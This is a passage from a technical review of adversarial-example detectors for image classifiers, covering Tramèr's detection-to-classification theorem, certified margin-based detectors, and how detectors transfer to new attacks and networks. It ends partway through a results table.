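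The 3% figure probably overstates the protection. Raising κ increases the step count only indirectly, and Zhao and colleagues dismissed a direct attack as infeasible because the count has no gradient. Chen and colleagues got around the same obstacle in CPR with an approximate gradient. Against those attacks, CPR on an adversarially trained network failed on 43.3% of CIFAR-10 images, including ordinary images that it refused or misclassified. The budgets and measures differ, but both systems depend on how easily a short attack can change the label, and only CPR was tested against an attack aimed directly at that check.

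## The view that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Refusing an altered input should be easier than classifying it correctly, because refusing doesn't require working out what the original was. Tramèr proved a limit on how much easier it can be. One can turn any detector that works against attacks at distance ε into a classifier that never refuses and is right just as often against attacks at distance ε/2. The classifier may be far too slow to run, but the proof lets researchers check claims about detectors against what they know about classifiers.

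Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector that achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the result is correct, the theorem implies that there is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget. Few researchers would accept such a jump without a very careful check, and he argues that the detector deserves the same check.

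### From a detector to a classifier

The construction treats the detector and its classifier as one system. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the new classifier does the following:

1. It runs the system on x̂ and returns the label if the system accepts.
2. If the system refuses, it searches every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that point.
3. If no such point exists, it returns a random label.

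Suppose inputs are positions on a number line and ε is 4. The original input is at 10 and shows a cat. The system accepts everything from 9 to 11 as a cat, refuses everything else up to 14.5, and accepts positions above 14.5 as a dog. It is robust to upward moves from this input, because an attacker who moves the input up by at most 4 can reach only correct answers and refusals. If an attacker moves the input from 10 to 12, which is half the budget, the system refuses, so the new classifier searches from 10 to 14. The only accepted points in that range are between 10 and 11, and all are labeled "cat".

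Moving the input to 13 uses more than half of the attacker's budget. The search then runs from 11 to 15 and may find a dog. The system was still correct to refuse the input at 13, but the refusal no longer leads to the right answer.

The general proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the attacker moves x to x̂, with a distance of at most ε/2 between them, and the new classifier gives a wrong label. If the label came from the first step, the system itself accepted x̂ with a wrong label. If it came from the second step, the search found an accepted point x′ with a wrong label, and

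$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

An attacker with the full budget could therefore have used x′ against the original system. If the label came from the third step, the system refused every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the unaltered input x, and the measure already counts that refusal as a failure. So every failure of the new classifier at ε/2 is a failure of the system at ε. The new classifier is also at least as accurate on ordinary inputs, because it copies every label the system gives.

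Error-correcting codes have the same property. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because neither error turns one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, because two flips turn 000 into a message such as 110, which is closer to 111.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a system can detect attacks at ε by refusing any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. If this system accepts an altered input x̂ with a wrong label, every point within ε/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the midpoint between x̂ and the original. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, so a change of at most ε/2 could have fooled the classifier. The system also refuses every ordinary image within ε/2 of a class boundary, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images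 to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

The CPR method of Chen and colleagues is a rough, fast version of this. It rejects inputs whose label a short attack can change. For a perturbation budget of 8/255, the proof requires a search radius of 4/255, nearly three times the radius CPR uses on CIFAR-10.

### What the theorem leaves open

The construction is hard to use mainly because of the search in its second step. A neural network's accepted region has no simple shape, so nobody knows an efficient way to find an accepted point near x̂ or to show that none exists. The theorem therefore implies only that a fast, reliable detector could be turned into a slow, reliable classifier, which doesn't rule out such a detector.

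Tramèr thinks a slow but robust classifier would be surprising, because nobody has found a way to turn extra computing time into robustness. Adversarially trained networks already classify 100% of their CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack but fail on new images, which suggests that they lack data more than computation. A classifier built from a detector needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses extra computation only when it classifies an input. Tramèr presents these points only as reasons to doubt a strong detector. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved that learning a robust classifier is possible but takes an impractical amount of computation, but the theorem does not extend those results to detectors.

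Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, do carry over. If no classifier can exceed a certain robust accuracy at ε without losing ordinary accuracy, no detector can exceed it at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives ε/2 here, but his theorem supports only 2ε.)

The factor of two is also an advantage for detection. The strongest CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 was between those figures. A detector that reached 79% at 8/255 would be consistent with everything known about classifiers and more useful than the classifier alone.

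The proof also requires a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality: the distance between two images can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. An attacker who puts a sticker on an object changes a small patch of the image by any amount, and researchers usually measure such an attack by the size of the patch. This measure violates the triangle inequality. If one patch changes the top left corner of an image and a second changes the bottom right, each patch is small, but a single patch covering both changes would have to cover almost the whole image. The theorem therefore does not apply to detectors of such patches.

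*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines refusal with transduction, in which the defender sees the test inputs before settling on a model. The paper cites earlier proofs that, for certain problems, this combination gives guarantees that neither technique can give alone. The method behind those proofs did badly with deep networks under strong attacks. In this setting, the paper also applies Tramèr's method of turning a classifier into a detector, and shows that doing so reduces the amount of data needed for robustness on new inputs.

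### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. He chose ones whose papers gave enough figures for a conversion, which excluded those that reported only an AUROC. Where a paper gave error rates, he used

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{ordinary error})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the last term is the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. The sum may count the same image twice, so the true claim could be stronger. He then compared each result with the most robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. The table shows the five detectors explained earlier in this report.

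| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
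| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known. Tramèr describes these 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 implied a robust accuracy of 75%, while the best classifier reached 30%. But the gap is only seven points for Feinman and colleagues' detector, four for Grosse and colleagues', and two for one ImageNet detector (7% against 5%). The other two detectors implied lower robust accuracy than the best classifiers, at 66% against 79% on CIFAR-10 and 30% against 55% on ImageNet.

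Most of these papers had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Tramèr reads such results as estimates of the worst case, though some may not have been intended that way. The audit is therefore strong evidence that these figures don't measure security, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate for the attacks tested. Other researchers had already defeated several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

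Tests against informed attackers sometimes gave implausible results. On CIFAR-10, a detector from a 2021 paper had an error rate of 5% on clean images and missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks, at a false positive rate of 20% and an ℓ2 budget of 4. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 56%, while the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that budget. On MNIST, the same paper allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace the image with a genuine image of another digit. No detector should be able to catch such a replacement, so the attack in the test was probably too weak.

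### Detectors that come with a proof

Some defences have a proven bound that covers every change within the budget, so their certified accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of attack. Tramèr compared two such defences for CIFAR-10, a detector that Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter published in 2021 and a classifier from 2020. The detector had almost the same certified robust accuracy as the classifier at twice the budget. The detector had 37% at 8/255, compared with 39% for the classifier at 4/255, and 32% at 16/255, compared with 33% for the classifier at 8/255.

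The match is striking, but it covers only two pairs of figures, and the theorem implies less here than it seems to. Extra computation helps with certification, because a program with unlimited time could check every allowed change. A slow classifier with record certified accuracy would therefore not be surprising, so a fast certified detector could outperform certified classifiers without any wider breakthrough. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, improved on the 2021 design by giving the network several refusal classes instead of one. Adding classes alone could make the model degenerate, so they also changed the training to make the network use all of them.

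*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives a simple argument for certified detection. Suppose there is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε of an input. If the input was made by changing an original by at most ε, the original is one of those points and has the same label, so the change didn't affect the classifier's answer. A system that rejects every input without such a proof therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

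To find a proof, Wong and Kolter calculate a simply shaped region that contains every output the network could produce for inputs within ε of the original. If no output in the region would change the label, no allowed change to the input can do so either. The region also includes outputs the network cannot produce, so the proof sometimes fails for an input that is safe. The system also refuses ordinary inputs that are close to a class boundary. The proof concerns only changes of label, so a photograph that the classifier gets wrong from the start may still pass.

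### Why small margins give attacks away

A cheaper proof limits how fast the network's output can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance moves the list of class scores by at most L times that distance:

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2 \leq L\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to detect attacks. Its signal is the margin q, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. To change the label, an attacker must first reduce the original margin to zero and then build a new one in favour of the wrong class. If the scores can't change fast enough as the input changes, little of the perturbation budget is left for the second step.

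Let y be the class that the network gives the original x, and let j be the class it gives the altered input x̂. The lead of y over j at x is at least q(x), because y leads every other class by at least that much. In the same way, the lead of j over y at x̂ is at least q(x̂). The attack has therefore changed the difference between the two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂). When a list of scores moves by some ℓ2 distance, the difference between any two of its entries changes by at most √2 times that distance. The extreme case is one score rising while the other falls by the same amount. For an attack with ℓ2 length at most ε, this gives

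$$q(\hat{x}) + q(x) \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$$

The system sees x̂ but not x. A margin is never negative, though, so every successful attack has

$$q(\hat{x}) \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$$

Refusing all inputs with margins up to this value catches every successful attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. An attacker who starts from an image with a margin of 0.3 can reach a margin of at most 0.41 in the wrong class, so the system refuses the altered image. The attacker can't change the label of an image with a margin of 1.

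The rule also refuses every ordinary image with a margin below 0.71. It accepts only those whose label no attack within the budget can change, and the classifier would give altered versions of those the same label without a detector. The full threshold therefore can't raise robust accuracy with detection above the robust accuracy that the same bound certifies for the classifier alone, though it does replace wrong answers with refusals.

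Halving the threshold does raise robust accuracy with detection, and this factor of two is the same as in Tramèr's theorem. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved that if a network refuses every input whose label it can't certify within ε/2, it never gives different labels to two accepted inputs at most ε apart. In the example, the threshold falls to 0.35, so the system accepts an ordinary image with a margin of 0.5. An attacker who starts from that image can reach a margin of at most 0.21 in the wrong class, which the system still refuses.

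But the lower threshold protects only images that the system would have accepted unaltered. If an attacker starts from an image with a margin of 0.1, the bound allows the altered image to have a margin of 0.61 in the wrong class, which would pass the lower threshold. Attackers choose their own images on a service that screens uploads, so the stronger guarantee of the full threshold may justify the extra refusals.

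Some tradeoff of this kind may be unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in two-class problems where the classifier may refuse to answer, refusal can add robustness only by worsening performance on ordinary inputs, whatever rule decides which inputs to refuse.

### Global bounds and local estimates

The proof depends on a valid L. A global bound holds for all inputs, and a defender can calculate it once, before deployment. The usual method finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies these factors. If ten layers can each double a change, the bound is 1,024. The true figure is usually much lower, because the changes that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) warns that such a loose bound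 makes a network refuse more inputs than necessary. For an ordinary pre-trained network, the threshold may be higher than any margin the network produces, and the system would then refuse every input.

One remedy is to use the bound during training. Leino and colleagues add a refusal output whose score depends on the bound, and penalise the network whenever that output scores highest. The network then learns to separate the classes without its outputs becoming too sensitive to small input changes. On MNIST, they certified correct answers for 63% of test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. They also proved that, for any finite set of images that a network can certify with local bounds, some network can certify the same images with a global bound, though training may not find that network.

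A local bound covers only the points within ε of one input. It can be much tighter than a global bound, but the system has to recalculate it for each input. If it is a true upper bound, the certificate is as valid as one based on a global bound.

Zhang and colleagues use something weaker for pre-trained networks, which is a local estimate from a pair of points. Their basic detector runs a ten-step BIM attack on the incoming input z, staying within the budget, and ends at a point z′. It then measures how far the margin of the predicted class fell on the way:

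$$L' = \frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}$$

Here q(z′) is negative if the search has changed the label. The detector substitutes L′ for L and z′ for the unknown original, and refuses the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 L′ε. The right-hand side equals q(z) − q(z′), so the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore refuses an input exactly when its own short attack changes the label. This is the same check as CPR, with the radius set to the whole budget.

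This view explains high detection rates. If z is a successful attack, the original image lies within the budget and has a different label, so an exhaustive search would catch every attack. A ten-step search may miss some, and an estimate from two points can't rule that out, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

The second detector also moves the input ten steps in the direction that raises its margin, and includes the distance moved in its test. Given the same search result, it rejects every input that the basic detector rejects, and can also reject inputs whose label the search almost changed.

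To separate detections their theorem guarantees from those they only observed, Zhang and colleagues report a certified share, the percentage of successful attacks that the detector refused and for which L′ was high enough to satisfy the theorem. The required L′ depends on the margin of the original image, so researchers can calculate this share in a test but can't determine which refusals qualify when the system is in use. The condition also depends on the search result for one particular altered image, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the detector would catch a different alteration of the same photograph.

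SortNet is a network whose design guarantees L = 1, so it allows a direct comparison between the global bound and the local estimate. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, the rule with the global bound caught every attack and refused 58.5% of ordinary images. The basic detector with its local estimate caught 99.5% of attacks and refused 35.3% of ordinary images. Its certified share was 65.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their global rule beats a baseline that refuses any input with a certified radius below the budget. That baseline refused 86% of ordinary images on SortNet. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, so the two rules are algebraically the same and should refuse the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the results differ, so the claimed improvement is doubtful until someone does.

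### Attacks caught and ordinary images refused

The table shows results for three standard pre-trained networks. VGG16 classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other two classify ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a design that divides the image into small squares and learns which squares to relate to one another. Each cell gives the share of successful BIM attacks caught, the share of ordinary images refused, and the certified share.

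| Network | ℓ2 budget | Basic detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% / 29.5% / 76.4% | 100% / 29.9% / 75.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% / 92.7% / 82.6% | 100% / 93.6% / 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% / 9.0% / 20.4% | 99.7% / 9.4% / 63.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6% / 34.4% / 38.1% | 99.3% / 32.8% / 80.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4% / 2.8% / 35.1% | 100% / 3.6% / 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 97.0% / 14.0% / 39.8% | 99.0% / 15.4% / 72.3% |

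The second figure in each cell matters because, at a budget of 0.5, it shows that a service built on VGG16 would turn away more than nine in ten honest users, even though the first figure alone would suggest that the problem is solved.

The ImageNet results look better partly because the same ℓ2 budget is a much smaller change there. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over an image changes each value by about 2.3 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.3 on ImageNet at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. Zhang and colleagues also tried an ℓ∞ version of the second detector on VGG16. At a budget of 2/255, it caught every attack but also rejected 90.5% of ordinary images. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses a budget four times as large.

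Detectors without a proof can be more practical at the larger budgets. On VGG16 at a budget of 0.5, ContraNet, which redraws each image from its label, caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 9.0% of ordinary images. On ViT-B/16, Zhang and colleagues compared their second detector with A²D, which also measures how easily an attack can change the label. At a budget of 0.1, A²D caught 89.5% of attacks and refused 11.2% of ordinary images, and their detector did better on both measures. At a budget of 1.0, their detector caught 99.3% of attacks but refused 26.6% of ordinary images, while A²D caught 93.1% and still refused 11.2%.

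They also ran an attack designed with knowledge of the detectors, which looks for the wrong answer with the largest possible margin. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught every successful attack. On ImageNet at 0.1, the basic detector caught 87.4% of successful attacks, but its certified share fell from about 20% to 2.8%. Taking the highest of several estimates of L′ raised the certified share to 89.1%, and in other tests it raised the false positive rate by at most 7.3 percentage points. An attacker could also try to evade these detectors by looking for altered images on which the ten-step search fails, which this attack didn't do.

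### The effect of adversarial training

Whether a detector refuses an ordinary image depends on how close the image lies to a class boundary, and adversarial training moves the boundaries away from such images. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 PGD attacks with a budget of 0.5, then applied the same detectors to it unchanged. The table shows results for the second detector. The detection rates come from BIM attacks for the naturally trained network and PGD attacks for the adversarially trained one.

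| ℓ2 budget | Natural training: attacks caught | Ordinary images refused | Adversarial training: attacks caught | Ordinary images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 99.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 75.8% | 99.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 32.2% |

Training with random noise instead of attacks also helped, but less. It brought the refusal rate at 0.5 down to 51.5%.

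The gain came entirely from the classifier. The basic detector rejects an ordinary image exactly when a short attack can change its label, so its false positive rate also measures how fragile the network is. That rate fell from 92.7% to 29.8% at a budget of 0.5. A detector based on distance to a decision boundary improves as the network becomes more robust, whereas density and LID were poor at finding an adversarially trained network's errors in tests by Pang and colleagues.

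Even so, the second detector still refuses nearly a third of ordinary images at 0.5. Adversarial training also usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues don't report this network's accuracy or certified share, and without the accuracy, readers can't tell how many ordinary images the system would both accept and classify correctly.

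## Whether a detector recognises attacks and networks it was not trained on

Most detectors have no proof that they work against every attack within the budget. Many learn from examples of certain attacks on a certain network, but attackers develop new methods and engineers replace classifiers. Either change can make a detector fail, even against an attacker who ignores the detector and tries only to fool the classifier.

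A detector can fail on new attacks or networks for at least four reasons. Its signal may reverse, or it may have learned a pattern that only one attack produces. Its threshold may not suit the new scores, or the new network's activations may not correspond to the old one's. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a poor test result is hard to interpret until we know its cause.

### A signal that reverses

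Ma and colleagues trained three detectors on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM, a single-step attack, and tested them on four multi-step attacks. One detector used kernel density, one used dropout uncertainty, and one used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many directions an input's neighbours spread out in. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC after training on FGSM, followed by the AUROC after training on the attack in that column.

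| Measurement | FGSM | BIM, stopped at first wrong label | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.692 / 0.684 | 0.897 / 0.987 | 0.857 / 0.858 | 0.912 / 0.914 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.817 / 0.816 | 0.027 / 0.973 | 0.868 / 0.874 | 0.913 / 0.914 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.823 / 0.825 | 0.916 / 0.998 | 0.899 / 0.959 | 0.933 / 0.989 |

The uncertainty detector had an AUROC of 2.65% on the 50-step version of BIM. Given a random attacked image and a random unattacked one, it rated the attacked image as more suspicious less than 3% of the time, so its scores separate the two groups very well but rank the unattacked images as more suspicious.

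An FGSM image tends to end up near a class boundary, where uncertainty is high, so the detector learned that high uncertainty indicates an attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that 50 steps of BIM push an image well past the boundary. Feinman and colleagues had found that uncertainty there is usually lower than for the original image.

Uncertainty is a single number, so a logistic regression learns little from the training attack except whether high or low values are suspicious. The detector trained on FGSM learned the wrong direction for 50-step BIM and scored an AUROC of 0.0265. The table supports this explanation, because reversing that detector's ranking would give 0.9735, almost the same as the 0.9732 scored by the detector trained on 50-step BIM.

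The defender can't fix this by reversing the rule, because the AUROC on FGSM would then fall from 0.705 to about 0.295. Refusing images with either unusually high or unusually low uncertainty would cover both cases, but both ends of the range would then produce false positives. If the defender can tolerate refusing 5% of ordinary images, the threshold at each end can refuse perhaps 2.5%, and the detector misses more adversarial images from both attacks.

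Kernel density is also a single number, and it scored about the same on three of the attacks whichever attack it was trained on. On 50-step BIM, its score fell from 0.987 to 0.897. This account doesn't explain the fall, since the direction was clearly right, and Ma and colleagues don't explain it either.

LID transferred better than uncertainty because it seems to rise both for attacks that stop near a boundary and for attacks that go far past it. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. But training on FGSM lowered the LID detector's score by 0.056 to 0.082 on three of the four new attacks. The detector combines estimates from 26 layers, and the best weights for FGSM are probably not the best for CW.

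The LID detector also scored higher on those three unfamiliar attacks than on FGSM. An unfamiliar attack can be easier to detect than a familiar one if it leaves a stronger trace. Researchers therefore need to compare the transfer score with the score after training on the new attack to see how much unfamiliarity lowers the score, because the transfer score also depends on how hard the attack is to detect. The LID test used only one training attack and one CIFAR-10 network, and Ma and colleagues call it preliminary.

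### Patterns that only one attack produces

A detector can also fail because the signal it learned is missing. Gong and colleagues' image classifier caught nearly all FGSM images but didn't transfer to JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. A detector learns to use anything that separates its training examples, and FGSM provides an easy clue by making changes of equal size to almost every pixel. Without this clue, the detector's AUROC falls towards 0.5 but not far below it.

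Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, try to avoid such clues by measuring an image's meaning. Their detector uses a model like CLIP to score how well the image fits a fixed list of general descriptions, arranged in seven groups, and summarises the scores in 43 numbers. These numbers measure how the scores spread across the groups, whether related descriptions get similar scores, how far the scores are from those of ordinary images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses the 43 numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

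They trained this network on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks, none of which targeted the detector. MI-FGSM resembles PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next. Flow moves pixels, which bends the image slightly. The table shows the AUROC averaged over three datasets and three image encoders.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Lowest of the nine PGD-trained results |
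|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.922 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.924 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.901 |

The loss tends to be larger for attacks that differ more from PGD. It is smallest for AutoAttack, which includes refined versions of PGD and had the same ℓ∞ budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the "AutoAttack" in these tests was a simpler iterative attack with 20 steps. The loss is largest for Flow, even though it was the easiest attack to detect when the detector was trained on it. Flow evidently leaves a strong trace, but some of that trace differs from PGD's.

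Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector may miss many unfamiliar attacks, despite AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97. They don't report the share it catches at a fixed false positive rate, but they do for a reduced version trained and tested on PGD. That version had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The share caught could well be lower for Flow, where the AUROC was 0.928.

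The model's confidence alone, which can be used without any attack examples, had a higher AUROC than the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 tests, including all four attacks on Tiny-ImageNet with one of the encoders. But it was far less consistent, and its AUROC fell to 0.583 for CW on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Training on PGD examples therefore made detection more reliable across datasets.

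Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a common division of detectors into supervised ones, which use attack examples in training, and unsupervised ones, which use only ordinary data. An unsupervised detector can't learn the by-products of one particular attack, but its designers may still choose a statistic that a new attack leaves unchanged.

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and released their testing framework so that others can add detectors. They used attacks made both with and without full access to the classifier. A shared set-up matters because separate papers often use different networks, which can change a detector's score even on a familiar attack, as happened with LID.

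### A threshold that no longer fits

A detector's scores may all shift while it still ranks attacked images above ordinary ones. The shift doesn't change AUROC, but a deployed system uses a fixed threshold, so it can reject far too many ordinary inputs or accept far too many attacks.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) proposes and tests a detector that turns pixel values into whole numbers and rounds each to a neighbouring prime. A value of 0.38 becomes 38, and a secret bit for that pixel decides whether it is rounded down to 37 or up to 41. The detector then finds the nearest reference images, first by their activations in a network and then by their rounded pixels. An attack should move the activations towards the wrong class but change the rounded pixels differently, so that the two sets of neighbours no longer match. A conventional classifier trained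 on attack examples uses six numbers summarising the mismatch to decide whether the image is adversarial.

Kaul and colleagues trained this classifier on FGSM and PGD images made with a ResNet-18, then tested it on four other attacks. These included Square, which changes random square patches, a spatial attack, which shifts or rotates the image, and a patch attack, which pastes in a small pattern. In a second test, they trained on attacks against the ResNet-18 and tested on attacks against FourierNet, a network with a different design.

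They report accuracy, precision and the share of attacks caught. If we assume that half of the test images are attacked, which closely fits all three measures, we can also calculate the share of ordinary images refused. Each cell in the table shows the share of attacks caught, then the share of ordinary images refused.

| Test | Prime quantization | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
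| New attack: CW | 100% / 5% | 90% / 10% | 51% / 9% |
| New attack: Square | 98% / 11% | 99% / 10% | 85% / 9% |
| New attack: spatial | 99% / 8% | 95% / 10% | 80% / 8% |
| New attack: patch | 100% / 10% | 89% / 10% | 90% / 8% |
| New network: CW | 97% / 7% | 91% / 44% | 17% / 9% |
| New network: Square | 93% / 19% | 98% / 44% | 10% / 8% |
| New network: spatial | 93% / 5% | 92% / 44% | 37% / 9% |
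| New network: patch | 95% / 3% | 89% / 44% | 22% / 8% |
| New network: FGSM | 99% / 13% | 84% / 44% | 18% / 8% |
| New network: PGD | 99% / 3% | 93% / 44% | 21% / 9% |

In the second test, feature squeezing caught about as many attacks as in the first, but the share of ordinary images it rejected rose from 10% to 44%. Judged only by its detection rates, it would seem to transfer almost perfectly. The rejections probably rose because the new network's outputs change more when the detector simplifies an image, even an ordinary one, while the threshold stayed the same.

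The defender can correct such a threshold using only ordinary images, by running them through the new network and choosing a value that refuses an acceptable share. This restores the false positive rate but not the detection rate. Raising feature squeezing's threshold until it refuses only 10% of ordinary images would also let through some of the attacks it now catches, and these results don't show how many.

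Prime quantization did best in most of the tests. Its accuracy on the four new attacks was between 93.5% and 97.5%, compared with 96.8% to 98.0% in Kaul and colleagues' main tests. Feature squeezing was slightly ahead on Square, at 94.5% against 93.5%, although Kaul and colleagues say that prime quantization consistently outperformed the alternatives. All the accuracies in these two tests are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with about 200 images per test. If so, the difference on Square comes from two images.

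Two other details weaken the result. The false positive rate of prime quantization varies from 3% to 19% across attacks in the second test. A fixed detector should reject the same share of the same ordinary images whichever attack is being tested, as feature squeezing does. Either the images or the detector must have changed, and Kaul and colleagues don't explain which. The method is also sensitive to its settings, so those that suit one network may not suit another. In a separate test, increasing the number of nearby reference images from 8 to 10 lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 86.15%.

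A high AUROC with only moderate accuracy is often a sign of a badly placed threshold. Kaul and colleagues also tested their detector on images altered to fool LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. For PGD attacks on one dataset, its AUROC was 0.99 but its accuracy was 89.5%. If the scores of attacked and ordinary images followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 95% at that AUROC.

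Detectors for jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse, have similar trouble with thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the chatbot. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target. But at the new thresholds, the detectors mostly missed some kinds of jailbreak, in some cases despite a high AUROC.

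### Activations that don't correspond

The Mahalanobis detector failed in the opposite way from feature squeezing. It still refused 8% or 9% of ordinary images in the second test, but it caught only 10% to 37% of attacks. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch most attacks would probably make it refuse many more ordinary images.

One possible cause is that the detector was still using the old network's activations, which may show little sign of attacks on another network. Giving it the new network's activations would create a different problem, because the same unit can respond to different features in different networks. Suppose the fifth unit in a layer responds to wings in one network and to wheels in another. A detector that has learned the first network's usual activations for aeroplanes will misjudge the second's, even if both networks classify aeroplanes perfectly. If the layers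 have different sizes, the detector can't run at all. The defender can recompute class means or densities from ordinary images, but a detector trained on attack examples also needs new attack examples.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to reuse a trained detector on a new network. The detector compresses the activations from each of four stages of the old network into a list of 128 numbers. A second part, the graph module, measures how similar the four lists are to one another, combines them and produces a score. They keep this module unchanged and train only the step that prepares the new network's activations for it.

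For each stage i, the system runs the image through both networks and gets a list v_i^t from the new one and a list v_i^s from the old one. A small network R_i looks at both lists and corrects the new one:

$$\tilde{v}_i^t = v_i^t + 0.1 \tanh\left(R_i([v_i^t, v_i^s])\right)$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. This keeps the result close to the new network's own activations and prevents the system from replacing them with the old network's.

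They tested replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-34, a ResNet-34 with a ResNet-18, and a ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2, a smaller network of a different design. Unlike the other tests here, theirs used only attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be against attacks that ignore the detector, but the methods can still be compared.

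Applying the old detector directly to the new network gave an average AUROC of 0.299. The score was 0.444 and 0.311 for the two changes between ResNets, and 0.141 for the change to MobileNetV2. These scores are below 0.5, like the uncertainty detector's, but they don't show that the signal reversed. If the new activations contained no useful information for the detector, it would score 0.5 against an attacker who ignored it. An attacker who deliberately lowers the detector's output can push the score below 0.5 by making attacked images look more ordinary to the detector than unaltered images do.

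The realistic alternative is to train a new detector of the same design from scratch. The table shows how well both options perform as the share of the training data that the defender can use for the new network varies. Each cell gives the AUROC of the retrained detector, followed by that of GraphRectify.

| Share of data | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN | Average |
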